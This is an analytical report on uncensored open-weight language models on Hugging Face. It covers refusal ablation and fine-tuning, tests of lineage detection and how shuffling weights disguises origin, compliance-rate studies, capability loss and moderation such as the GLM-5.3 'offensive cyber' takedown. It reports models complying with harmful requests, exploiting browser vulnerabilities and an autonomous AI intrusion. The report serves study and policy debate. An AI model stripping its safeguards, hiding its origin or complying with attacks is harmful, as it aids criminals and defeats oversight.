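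The best example involving a real composite model from the hub is StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which contains some layers from Mistral 7B and others of a different design. Zhu and colleagues compared it with Mistral 7B part by part and found that the two models probably share the embedding layer and some attention matrices. This kind of test could expose a passthrough merge, where whole layers survive unchanged, but an averaged merge has no intact parts to find.

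The low cosines that Li and colleagues measured suggest a possible way to search for an averaged model's parents. A researcher would subtract the family's base model from the merge and from every candidate, then compare the directions of the differences. If the parents' changes are unrelated and equally large, the change in an even merge of n parents has a cosine of 1/√n with each parent's change. That is 0.71 for two parents and 0.41 for six, far above the 0.02 typical of unrelated changes. Close relatives of the true parents would also score highly, and a deleted parent would still be missing from the candidates. None of these studies tests such a search on hub merges.

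They also do not report separate results for refusal-ablated models. Basic ablation should be easy to detect if the parent model is available, because it leaves a rank-one difference in each edited matrix. If someone then fine-tunes or merges the ablated model, the later changes obscure that pattern.

### Compression, further training and disguise

The table shows how changes after publication affect each method. Entries with "should" are inferences from how the method works, and the others come from the studies.

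| Method | Compression | Shuffled units | Long further training | Deliberate disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, basic test | should work, since rounding keeps the units in order | fails | works after 750 billion tokens | fails if someone shuffles the units |
| Zhu and colleagues, robust test | should work | works | works | works after retraining of single layers |
| Nikolić and colleagues | should work if outputs change little | no effect | may miss the link | not designed for it |
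| Li and colleagues | 97% correct at 8 bits with one witness | should fail | weaker if one model changed far more | not tested |
| MoTHer | loses less than 1 point at 8 bits | should fail | may reverse the direction | should fail against shuffling |
| Spanner | distance of 0.02 at 8 bits, 0.26 at 4 bits | no effect | nearly loses the link | not tested |

Compression matters most in practice, since about two thirds of the uncensored repositories in the 10a Labs survey are repackaged copies. Investigators first have to convert a GGUF file back into ordinary matrices, and the rounding errors from compression remain. In Ritch's measurements, a 4-bit copy was 0.26 from its original, further than a typical fine-tuned model is from its parent (0.14). The squares of small, unrelated changes roughly add, so a 4-bit copy of a fine-tuned model would be about √(0.26² + 0.14²) = 0.30 from the base model.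 The fine-tuned model it was made from would be only slightly closer, at 0.26.

Long further training affects some methods much more than others. Ritch's distance reached a median of 1.44 for nine models whose developers had continued general training, close to the 1.57 of unrelated models. Zhu and colleagues' test still recognized Llemma's origin after 750 billion tokens of further training. An investigator comparing two models of the same architecture should therefore use that test before concluding that they are unrelated.

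The easiest way to disguise a model's origin is to shuffle a layer's units and reorder the next layer to match. The model's answers stay the same, but subtracting the parent's weights no longer reveals the relationship. Swapping the top two rows of the parent matrix in the first example produces a difference with entries as large as 4.

Zhu and colleagues designed their robust test for this case. In most current language models, each unit has two sets of incoming weights, and anyone who moves one set has to move the other with it. The test pairs the units of two models twice, once by each set's activations. If the models are related, the two pairings agree, whatever order the units are in. The test still detected the link when Zhu and colleagues replaced one layer at a time with a newly trained layer twice as wide. The robust test no longer guarantees exact p-values, though its results for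 unrelated models were spread as evenly as true p-values would be.

Shuffling does not affect output-based tests, but a dishonest developer could train a model to answer differently or add noise to its answers. Nikolić and colleagues do not consider such adversaries. *Stemma* (2026), a newer test that allows for differences in how a service runs the suspect model, also assumes that nobody has altered the model or its interface to avoid detection.

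### Checking the whole hub

Ritch compared 101 parent labels on Hugging Face with measured distances. Two models appeared unrelated to their listed parent. Another 11 were related to their listed parent but closer to a different model. Eight of these came from one project, which listed Qwen3-1.7B as their parent. They were at a distance of 0.287 from that model but only 0.003–0.004 from its base version. Ritch does not claim that these labels are certainly wrong, and the models were not a random sample of the hub.

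A larger check would be affordable. On 23 November 2026, the hub listed 3,265,679 models, 441,895 of them tagged for text generation. The estimate below assumes that each text-generation model has 8 billion parameters and that a graphics processor costs $1.80 an hour, as in Ritch's tests.

| Step | Published or assumed speed | Processor time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize each model with Spanner | 16.7 hours per 1,000 models | 7,400 hours | $13,000 |
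| Compare all 98 billion pairs | 1 millisecond per pair | 27,000 hours | $49,000 |
| Find the direction of one link per model | 3 minutes per link | 22,000 hours | $40,000 |

The total is about $100,000, or a little over three weeks on 100 processors. The cost of the second step is the least certain, because Ritch says only that a comparison takes milliseconds. At five milliseconds, that step alone would cost about $240,000, though comparing models only within their own family would reduce that considerably. Li and colleagues' main evaluation took eight hours for 160 parent-child pairs, which gives the figure of three minutes per link.

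Methods without such short summaries would be far too slow at this scale. AWM, a weight-based method that slightly outperformed Spanner on its own benchmark, would need about 15 seconds per pair, or 86 days to compare every pair among 1,000 models of this size. Comparing all 98 billion pairs would take about 46,000 years on one processor.

Outsiders would also have to download the models, which Hugging Face already stores. At 16 GB each, the models total about 7 million GB, which would take 65 days to download over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Extending the check to all 3.3 million models would require other methods, because Spanner handles only language models.

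Errors would be a bigger obstacle than cost. A threshold that wrongly accepts 1% of unrelated pairs would produce nearly a billion false links among 98 billion pairs, or about 2,000 for every model. Keeping only each model's closest match would remove most of these, but it would also leave each merge with only one parent. If parent and child were then reversed in 4.7% of the remaining links, as in Li and colleagues' one-witness test, about 21,000 models would be listed as the parent of the model they came from.

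## Do uncensored models behave as their labels say?

Uncensored models mostly behave as their labels say, but not completely. In tests based on two of the surveys, they answered 69% and 80% of harmful requests, while the ordinary models tested alongside them answered 23% and 19%. The typical uncensored model still refuses some requests, though popular descriptions such as Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describe models that "will never refuse". The label also doesn't indicate which requests a model will refuse or how the modification affected its other abilities.

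### Twenty models and fifty requests

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 modified and five unmodified models on 50 harmful requests. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified models with 19.2%.

The 20 models were chosen by a script that looked for models that seemed to be modified and could run on a local machine, ranked those in each family by size, with a bonus for recent releases, and kept the highest-ranked. This ranking favoured large models, though Sokhansanj calls the sample representative. The smallest models in the sample have about 14 billion parameters, while the most common size in the survey is about 8 billion. Fifteen of the 20 have "abliterated" in their names. Ten have "Qwen", although the stated rule keeps only one model per family. The 80% is therefore better evidence about large refusal-ablated models than about uncensored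 models in general.

The five unmodified models are only a rough baseline. Judging by the names, just four of the 20 modified models descend from any of them. One of the five, a DeepSeek model, complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%.

Sokhansanj had an AI model draft the requests and then edited them by hand, avoiding well-known safety benchmarks because the makers of uncensored models might have trained on them. Some requests concern political content that Chinese rules restrict. Western developers may never have trained their models to refuse these, which probably raises the baseline compliance rate.

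GPT-5 sorted the answers into six categories. The 80% compliance rate includes both full and partial compliance, so a vague answer counts as much as a detailed one. Errors and nonsense, which made up 0.6% and 2.6% of the modified models' answers, count as non-compliance. Leaving them out would raise the rate to about 83%.

To check GPT-5's labels, Sokhansanj labelled 300 randomly chosen answers by hand. GPT-5's labels matched the hand labels on category for 99.3% of the answers and on whether the tested model had complied for 99.7%. The figures for the next best judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, were 85.3% and 97.3%. Sokhansanj also designed the test and was the only annotator, so the check can't show whether other people would label the answers the same way.

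### Why an earlier version reported 74%

10a Labs cites a compliance rate of 74.1%, which comes from the September 2025 preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. The preprint lists the same 20 modified models and gives a rate of 18.8% for the unmodified ones. Its judge was a different model, a version of Llama 70B that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model. When Sokhansanj later compared judges, this one agreed with the human labels on compliance only 89.0% of the time.

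The change of judge could explain the whole difference. Twenty models and 50 requests give 1,000 answers, so the rise from 74.1% to 80.0% is 59 more answers counted as compliance. A judge that is wrong 11% of the time would mislabel about 110 answers, which could account for the 59 if it mistook compliance for refusal more often than the reverse. The preprint also groups the requests differently, so some of the requests may have changed too.

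The standard deviation between the modified models fell from 16.2 points in the preprint to 11.4 in the later figures, so some of the variation in the preprint may have come from the judge rather than the models. The later figures are better to use.

### Results by method

Lin and colleagues ran a larger test, with 84 uncensored and 22 censored models. They used 55 requests, five from each of 11 categories of harm in a public dataset. The uncensored models answered 69.3% of the requests without using a known refusal phrase, and the censored models answered 23.1%.

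Lin and colleagues first picked 48 uncensored models, 12 for each production method. The other 36 of the 84 uncensored models (43%) are in the sample only because they were parents of those 48. Comparing each group with its parents is more informative than the overall average. The table also gives the average harmfulness of the answers, which GPT-4o scored from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Method | Compliance rate | Parents' compliance rate | Harmfulness | Parents' harmfulness |
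|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 77.6% | 20.6% | 4.43 | 1.71 |
| Refusal ablation | 68.0% | 12.5% | 4.32 | 1.52 |
| Merging | 65.8% | 62.5% | 4.03 | 3.83 |
| Compression | 68.1% | 71.9% | 4.39 | 4.47 |

Fine-tuning and ablation raised compliance by more than 55 points. Merging raised it by three points and compression lowered it by four. With about a dozen models per method, differences that small could easily be due to chance. Most uncensored repositories are compressed copies, and these behave much like the models they were made from.

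Merged models mostly inherit their parents' traits. The averaging formula does not favour compliance over refusal. If someone evenly merges a model with its ablated version, the result keeps half of the component that the ablation erased. Lin and colleagues describe one case in which the parents answered 47 and 26 of the 55 requests and the merge answered 32, a little below the midpoint of 36.5.

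Sokhansanj reports a merge that complied more often than one of its parents, and suggests that merging can weaken safeguards further. But the merge's other parents may have complied even more often than it did. Neither paper tests merges whose parents all refuse harmful requests, so the 65.8% applies only to merges already identified as uncensored, not to the many ordinary merges made for leaderboards or storytelling.

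The behaviour of a merge's parent models is a better guide to how the merge will behave than the merge method is. Many model pages do not name the parents, so users of those models cannot check how the parents behave.

### The trouble with counting refusal phrases

Lin and colleagues counted an answer as compliant if it contained none of 227 phrases, such as "As an AI language model, I cannot". This test is easy to run and repeat, but it counts a refusal in unusual words as compliant and a full answer that follows a warning about ethics as a refusal.

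The harmfulness scores suggest that the second error was common. For requests about hate, insults and violence, the uncensored models' compliance rate was only 53%, yet their answers averaged 4.47 out of 5. If every refusal scores 1 and no answer can score more than 5, the share of real answers must be at least

(4.47 − 1) / 4 ≈ 87%.

Across all requests, the average score of 4.24 gives a minimum compliance rate of 81%, compared with the 69.3% found by counting phrases. Even if refusals typically scored 2, the minimum would be about 75%. Both estimates assume that the averages include refusals, as Lin and colleagues' definition implies. The true compliance rate in their sample was therefore probably close to the 80% in Sokhansanj's.

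The phrase list may also distort the comparison between methods. Lin and colleagues took the 227 phrases from scripts that people use to delete refusals from training data. A model fine-tuned on data cleaned with such a script has seen few of these phrases and may refuse in other words, which the count would miss, while an ablated model has had no such training. Phrase counting shows fine-tuned models to be almost ten percentage points more compliant than ablated ones. The harmfulness scores give minimums of 86% for fine-tuned models and 83% for ablated ones, so most of that gap may come from how refusals were counted.

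*Guardrails Under Test*, a pilot study from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, tested 27 models, most of them ordinary, on terrorism-related requests and reports nearly 2,500 answers. Mixed answers, in which the model warned about the request and then supplied the content anyway, made up 15% of the total. Compliance rose from 17% when the user declared a harmful intent to 42% when the same request came with a research purpose. Rates from tests that word their requests differently are therefore hard to compare, even if both use a good judge.

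### Newer tests

The same pilot included two uncensored models that third parties had published on public repositories. One complied with 89% of the requests and the other with all of them. The article concludes that stripped models "comply with everything", but only one of the two did in this test. Two models are too few to show what is typical of uncensored models.

*Gemma 4 12B Unified*, a more detailed comparison published in August 2026 by the hobbyist project Abliterlitics, tested 12 published variants of one Google model on 400 requests. The variants were chosen for their popularity and recency. A language model judged every answer, reading both the reasoning and the final text. The original Google model complied with 21% of the requests. One variant, designed to change behaviour in a single area, complied with 24%. The other 11 complied with between 46% and 90%, with an average of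 73%.

All 11 variants have the same parent model and were given the same test, so neither the parent nor the test can explain the spread in their refusal rates. The rates of two variants with similar labels can differ by more than 40 percentage points. Variants with similar overall rates also often refused requests on different subjects.

The original model's 21% compliance rate is also misleading. Of the 84 requests it complied with, 56 were for copyrighted text, and it almost never complied in categories involving direct physical harm. The judge counted made-up lyrics and passages as refusals, so a variant that can no longer reproduce a text, or never could, appears to be refusing. Several variants scored lower than the original in the copyright category.

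Abliterlitics also counted refusal phrases as a cross-check. The results differed from the judge's by up to 13 points, too high for some variants and too low for others. The choice of method can therefore change which of two variants appears more compliant.

The share of answers counted as harmful still depends on which AI judge is used. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) tested 42 ablated models on 972 harmful requests and ran two widely used classifiers on the answers. Depending on the model, one classifier labelled 48% to 89% of the non-refusals harmful, and the other 16% to 76%. An answer that isn't a refusal can still be vague, wrong or off the point. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 requests and half of its other answers are useless. Its compliance rate is 80%, but only 40 answers contain what the user asked for.

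This is the largest of the 2026 tests, but it measures how well removal methods work on different generations of models, not how accurately uploaders label their work. The largest sample of published models here is still the 84 from Lin and colleagues' 2025 study, 0.7% of the models they surveyed.

### What happens to other abilities

Removing refusals changes weights that a model also uses for other tasks. Sokhansanj concludes that a model need not lose ability to become compliant, but bases this on the low rate of errors and nonsense. A model can write fluent sentences and still make more arithmetic mistakes, and the study did not test for that.

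Uncensored models usually score only slightly lower on tests of knowledge. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) measured six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. After ablation, four models scored slightly higher and two scored lower, and the largest change was a drop of 2.1 points. As a control, erasing a random direction instead of the refusal direction changed scores by at most 0.6 points. Most of the changes are too small to distinguish from chance on a test of this length.

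Mathematics is more sensitive, because one wrong step can spoil the whole answer. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared several ablation tools on a small group of models. Scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, changed by between +1.5 and −18.8 points, depending on the tool and the model. The gain is within the margin of error, but the loss, from about 71% to 52%, is outside it. Young ablated these models for the study, so the results show what hobbyists' tools can do rather than how the models people download perform.

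Abliterlitics tested published models, so its results are more relevant to users. On MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU, seven of the 12 variants lost two points or less. Four lost more than five points, and one of these fell from 50% to below 28%. All 12 scored 1.6 to 17.2 points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A drop in every variant is unlikely to be chance, but nobody has established its cause.

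The mathematics results show how the damage can occur. The Google model reasons at length before it answers, and sometimes it goes round in circles until it runs out of space. Its score is the share of problems it finishes multiplied by its accuracy on those:

| | Finished | Correct when finished | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.4% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| Variant with the largest loss | 61.8% | 86.0% | 53.1% |

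This variant lost 29 points overall but less than three on the problems it finished. It could still do the mathematics but often failed to stop reasoning and give an answer. A short multiple-choice test would miss this fault, but users would notice it after waiting minutes without getting a reply.

Refusal tests can also miss changes in a model's tone. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism consortium, told NPR that some ablated models respond to dangerous plans with cheerful encouragement. A compliance rate would not distinguish such a model from one that answers drily. Hunter's account is an impression from demonstrations, not a measurement.

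### How accurate are uploaders' claims?

Uploaders often support a claim of little or no damage with a number called KL divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predictions have moved from the original's. For each possible next token, it compares the original probability P with the new probability Q:

KL = Σ P · ln(P / Q)

The divergence is 0 when the two models' predictions are identical. If the original model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the altered one gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.037.

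Abliterlitics warns that the divergence figures on different model cards can't be compared, because uploaders use different data and methods. Even when divergence is measured in the same way, a low figure is little guarantee that a model has kept its abilities. The project measured the divergence of all 12 variants on the first token of their answers to 100 harmless requests. Two variants had almost the same divergence, 0.18 and 0.19, but one lost 6.2 points on MMLU-Pro and the other lost 0.2. The first token of an answer reveals little about whether the model will still reason sensibly thousands of tokens later.

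A claim of no loss would therefore be roughly true for about half of these variants and badly wrong for some others. None of these tests systematically compares the claims on model cards with how the models perform. Some uploaders are candid, such as the maker of the variant with the largest losses, who described it as a test of a method meant for bigger models. Another maker said that two variants had kept their abilities almost intact, which matches the measurements, but Abliterlitics had already shown that person the results.

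Some uploads do not work as published. Six of the variants had faulty configuration files, which Abliterlitics had to repair before the models would load. The maker of two of the variants changed the weights only very slightly and saved the results in a 16-bit format. Near 0.5, this format can store only values about 0.004 apart, so a weight that moves from 0.5 to 0.5004 rounds back to 0.5. Rounding erased most of the intended change, so despite their labels, these two models should behave almost exactly like Google's original.

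## What do hubs remove, and does removal work?

Hugging Face has removed at least one uncensored model that its maker advertised for cyberattacks, but it leaves thousands of other uncensored models online. Copies of a removed model can remain in other accounts and on other platforms. Nobody has measured whether people use a model less after the hub removes it.

### What the policy forbids

Hugging Face's content policy bans sexual content involving minors, non-consensual sexual content, the exposure of private information and breaches of intellectual property, according to *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks the terms of online platforms. The rule most relevant to uncensored language models, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, covers content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized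 access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code.

This rule depends on a model's purpose, but refusal ablation has no single purpose. The same edit makes a model more willing to write a violent scene for a novelist, test code for a security engineer or a virus for a criminal. Stokel-Walker likewise says that removing safeguards does not necessarily mean someone designed the model for attacks. The phrase about generating malicious code could be read more broadly to cover ablated models, since they will often write such code on request. But many ordinary models will also do so after a jailbreak, and a ban on every model capable of it would cover much of the hub.

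A less prominent clause might apply more broadly. Before uploading content, users must take "appropriate steps" to minimize the risk of people using it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Removing a model's refusals plausibly raises that risk. However, ConductAtlas labels this a duty of Australian users, and there is no sign that Hugging Face has used the clause against an uncensored language model.

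According to ConductAtlas's summary, Hugging Face's terms of service let it remove any content it considers a concern, even without a policy breach. Keeping uncensored models online is therefore a choice. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company called consent a core value and said it preferred that users and authors settle disputes between themselves, with staff "intervening only when necessary".

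The policy does not seem to have changed recently. Its text is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change by its last capture on 21 October 2026. Another ConductAtlas page lists the last update as 11 May 2026, but tracking began that day, so the date probably doesn't mark a real change.

Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face could eventually matter more. Nvidia's chief executive announced in September that the company had agreed to pay $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). The deal has not closed, but on 4 December EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, if regulators agree. Huang promises that the hub will keep supporting open models "from every model builder", but this leaves unclear what will happen to models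 whose refusals someone has removed.

### Warnings, flags and takedowns

Anyone can report a repository, and the report opens a public discussion on its page, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. Removal is the most severe of several possible outcomes.

| Measure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Audience tag | visitors see a warning and click to continue | 16.5% of the uncensored models in the survey by Lin and colleagues |
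| Access conditions | users must accept conditions before they can get the files | an ablated GLM-5.3 model by Audnai |
| Flag | the page goes offline, but the owner can still edit it and ask for reinstatement | an application whose gallery broke the policy |
| Removal | the repository disappears | Audnai's GLM-5.3 model "for offensive cyber" |

The "not for all audiences" tag is a weak restriction. ConductAtlas' *Not-For-All-Audiences Content Tagging* describes it as a way of gating models unsuitable for general audiences, but contributors add it themselves, and users can switch off the warning in their settings. The 16.5% figure, about 1,900 of 11,598 models, counts the models that uploaders tagged, not those the hub acted against.

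The flag in the table comes from a thread in which a staff member responded to a private report (no-mad, in *Illegal or restricted content*). The application's owner could get it back online by removing the offending material or adding safeguards. This remedy suits an image gallery, but adding safeguards back to an ablated model would undo the edit that was the reason for publishing it.

Hugging Face also works with Protect AI to scan models for malicious code, according to the Australian online safety regulator's page on Hugging Face. These scans protect users from code hidden in the files they load. They do not test what the model will write, so an ablated model with clean files can pass and still produce malware on request.

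### The GLM-5.3 takedown

In September 2026, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, exploited known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. With its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October, Hugging Face took down a version by the user Audnai whose name ended in "abliterated-for-offensive-cyber".

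Audnai's other ablated GLM-5.3 model stayed up. Its name is the same but without "for-offensive-cyber", and Audnai claims it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. If the two repositories held the same weights, the takedown changed little except how Audnai could advertise the model.

This fits a policy of judging models by their purpose, but other cases do not. A GLM-5.3 derivative by the user dealignai also remained online, although its page describes it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and its makers claim to have tested it on keyloggers (programs that secretly record typing) and ransomware. Huihui-ai's "CyberStrike-OffSec" model and a DeepSeek derivative marketed for cybersecurity stayed up too. Security firms do use "offensive" for authorized break-in tests, so the word alone does not prove that a model breaks the rules. But Hugging Face did not apply that reading to Audnai. Perhaps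 staff acted on a complaint about one model and received none about the others. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference.

Enforcement also looks weak where the policy is explicit. In July 2026, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* reported almost no safeguards against non-consensual intimate images in Spaces, the applications that run on Hugging Face's own site. Many uncensored language models may therefore remain available as much because moderation is light as because the site has decided they are acceptable.

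### Who removed Triangle104?

The largest known disappearance is Triangle104, the account with 936 repackaged copies of uncensored models. 10a Labs reports that the account's profile and models "have been removed" since data collection ended in early March 2026, but does not identify who removed them. Either Hugging Face or the account's owner could have done so, and no public statement from either has turned up.

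Mradermacher had three times as many copies and was still active in mid-2026, which is weak evidence that the copies themselves did not prompt a ban. If Hugging Face had been enforcing a rule against repackaging uncensored models, it would have acted against that account first. It could still have acted over something unrelated, such as spam or a complaint about a single repository.

The 936 repositories also held far fewer than 936 models. Triangle104's *Llama*, a list the account published while it was online, includes six repositories for one model, Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, each at a different level of compression. If the account made six repositories for every model, its departure removed copies of about 156 models.

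10a Labs presents the case as evidence of persistence, stating that the 936 copies survive elsewhere as downstream copies, but it did not check this after the removal. Horwitz and colleagues found that almost nobody builds on compressed files, so the claim is doubtful if taken literally. More likely, the originals, or other accounts' copies of them, are still available. That would preserve access just as well, but confirming it would require looking up each model.

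### Do copies defeat removal?

Original uncensored models have an average of 2.4 repackaged copies in other accounts and formats, so if Hugging Face removes the original, a user can download a copy. 10a Labs concludes that such removals do not "meaningfully reduce availability". Hugging Face also does not control Ollama's registry. Lin and colleagues found 33% of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other platforms, mainly the Chinese services OpenCSG and ModelScope.

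Both numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Most copies are of a minority of originals, and when the hub deletes an original with no copies, it remains only on the computers of people who have already downloaded it. The search found copies of 33% of the models on the five platforms, but none of the other two thirds. Lin and colleagues also counted some unaltered base models, which are the most likely to be widely available, so the share among deliberately uncensored models may be lower.

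The opposing argument uses the same data. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, so acting against them would have a wider effect than acting against any three producers. 10a Labs also makes this argument, calling redistribution the "narrowest point" of the system. It is compatible with the first argument, which is about removing originals rather than copies.

A rough calculation shows how far the second approach could go. Suppose Hugging Face removed a model's original and everything published by the three accounts. If each copy had a 52% chance of belonging to one of them, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n copies survived would be

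1 − 0.52ⁿ.

| Copies of the model | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 5 | 96% |

The model that Venice.ai commissioned, with 73 copies, would almost certainly survive. Closing the three accounts would therefore make obscure models much harder to find but barely affect popular ones. The real chances of survival are probably somewhat lower than in the table, because an account like Triangle104 may hold several copies of the same model, which would all disappear with the account.

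The calculation also leaves out how people would respond. Anyone who has the original weights can compress them again, and conversion is largely automatic. When TheBloke, once a leading converter, became less active, others took over. The three accounts' output may also be replaceable, although a ban might deter successors in a way that a converter's loss of interest does not. Triangle104 has already left, which reduces how much a ban could remove. Excluding its copies, the other two accounts hold about 45% of the remainder.

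Hugging Face would also have to find the copies. Compression changes the files, so a byte-for-byte comparison with the original would not identify them. Many uploaders do not record the parent model, and the weight comparisons described earlier take computing power and could find only some of the unlabelled copies.

### A case from image models

The best count of what happens after a mass removal concerns Civitai, a platform for image models. After changing its rules, Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models designed to recreate the likeness of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, using a list of the deleted models held by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich.

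Roughly one in ten of the deleted models had reappeared on that hub, so deletion did not make them all unavailable. Copies of the others may be on sites that nobody checked, so the true share that survived may be higher.

Models of a person's face are only loosely comparable to uncensored language models. Fewer people want a model of one person's face than a general chatbot, so it is less likely to be re-uploaded. Users of a deleted chatbot can also switch to a close substitute, such as someone else's ablation of the same parent model, whereas a model of a particular person may have no substitute. Re-uploads of face models would therefore understate how easily users of uncensored language models could continue after a deletion.

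### What nobody has measured

Counting the copies that survive a removal doesn't show whether the removal worked, because people may not switch to them. Suppose a hub deletes the original repository of a model that gets 10,000 downloads a month, 4,000 from the original and 6,000 from copies. If the copies rise to 9,000 downloads a month, three quarters of the lost downloads have moved to them and the total falls by only 10%. If the copies stay at 6,000, the total falls by 40%, even though the copies survive in both cases.

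No published study has made this comparison for uncensored language models. It would require download counts from before the removal and data on similar models that stayed online, because interest in most models fades anyway. Researchers could partly test this with the Triangle104 account, because 10a Labs recorded its repositories while they were still on the hub. They could check how many of those models are still available and whether downloads of other copies rose after the account disappeared.

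Measuring the effect of a removal would also require looking beyond the hub. Removal doesn't affect copies that people already have, including those behind commercial services. If Hugging Face took down a model that is also on Ollama, new users could keep installing it from there, while Hugging Face's counters would show only a fall in downloads.

How often Hugging Face removes uncensored models is also unknown. Triangle104 and the GLM-5.3 version are cases that outsiders happened to notice. If staff quietly remove hundreds of models a month, the surveys' counts and the impression of lax enforcement would both need correcting.

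### Should hubs host these models at all?

Few people in this dispute believe that removing such models could keep them from a determined criminal. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that criminals could strip the safeguards themselves. Woodward worries about the added danger of giving everyone models with the safeguards already removed, and he wants a conversation with Hugging Face about hosting them. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called ablated models "certainly problematic", because open-weight models are now almost as capable as the best closed ones.

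Evidence that developers favour models they can install with one command supports Woodward's point that convenience matters. But people can now remove a model's refusals with one command too, using Heretic, according to 10a Labs. Someone who can run it needs only an unmodified open model, and no hub is proposing to remove those.

This leads some security researchers to focus on the release of capable open models. Saxe treats such a release as the emergency in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, and expects that training GLM-5.2 to answer any request "should be trivial". Saxe describes running it on eight H200s, which are expensive data-centre processors. An attacker with that equipment probably also has the skill to remove refusals, so taking down ready-made versions would do least against the best-equipped users. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*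 (2026) reported that Z.ai conceded it cannot control how people modify GLM-5.3 after release.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, denies that these models are made for harm. Weidmann calls safety alignment "censorship" and says that removing it turns a model into "an answering machine". Weidmann also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of Stokel-Walker's article. No survey has tested this claim, and researchers who run a model privately would leave no public trace.

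Researchers and defenders have practical reasons to want fewer refusals. Woodward accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face's network. Boudier (2026) recounts in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which did not work. Axios reports that the models' guardrails had blocked the work and that the staff turned to GLM-5.2. This is a good argument for having an open model at hand, but a weaker one for ablated models, because Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.2 evidently complied well enough.

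Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks and objects that nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research refusal ablation builds on, told Stokel-Walker: "I honestly feel a bit torn." He would like researchers to look for a middle way that lets people customize models without removing nearly every restriction.

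Several participants have a stake in the outcome. CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks and 10a Labs has a commercial interest in security, so both may gain business if the threat looks serious. Hugging Face benefits from hosting as many models as possible, and Weidmann is defending his own tool. 10a Labs's interest matters most for the claims that its data do not test, chiefly that removing originals barely affects supply. Its counts of repositories and accounts are easier for others to check.
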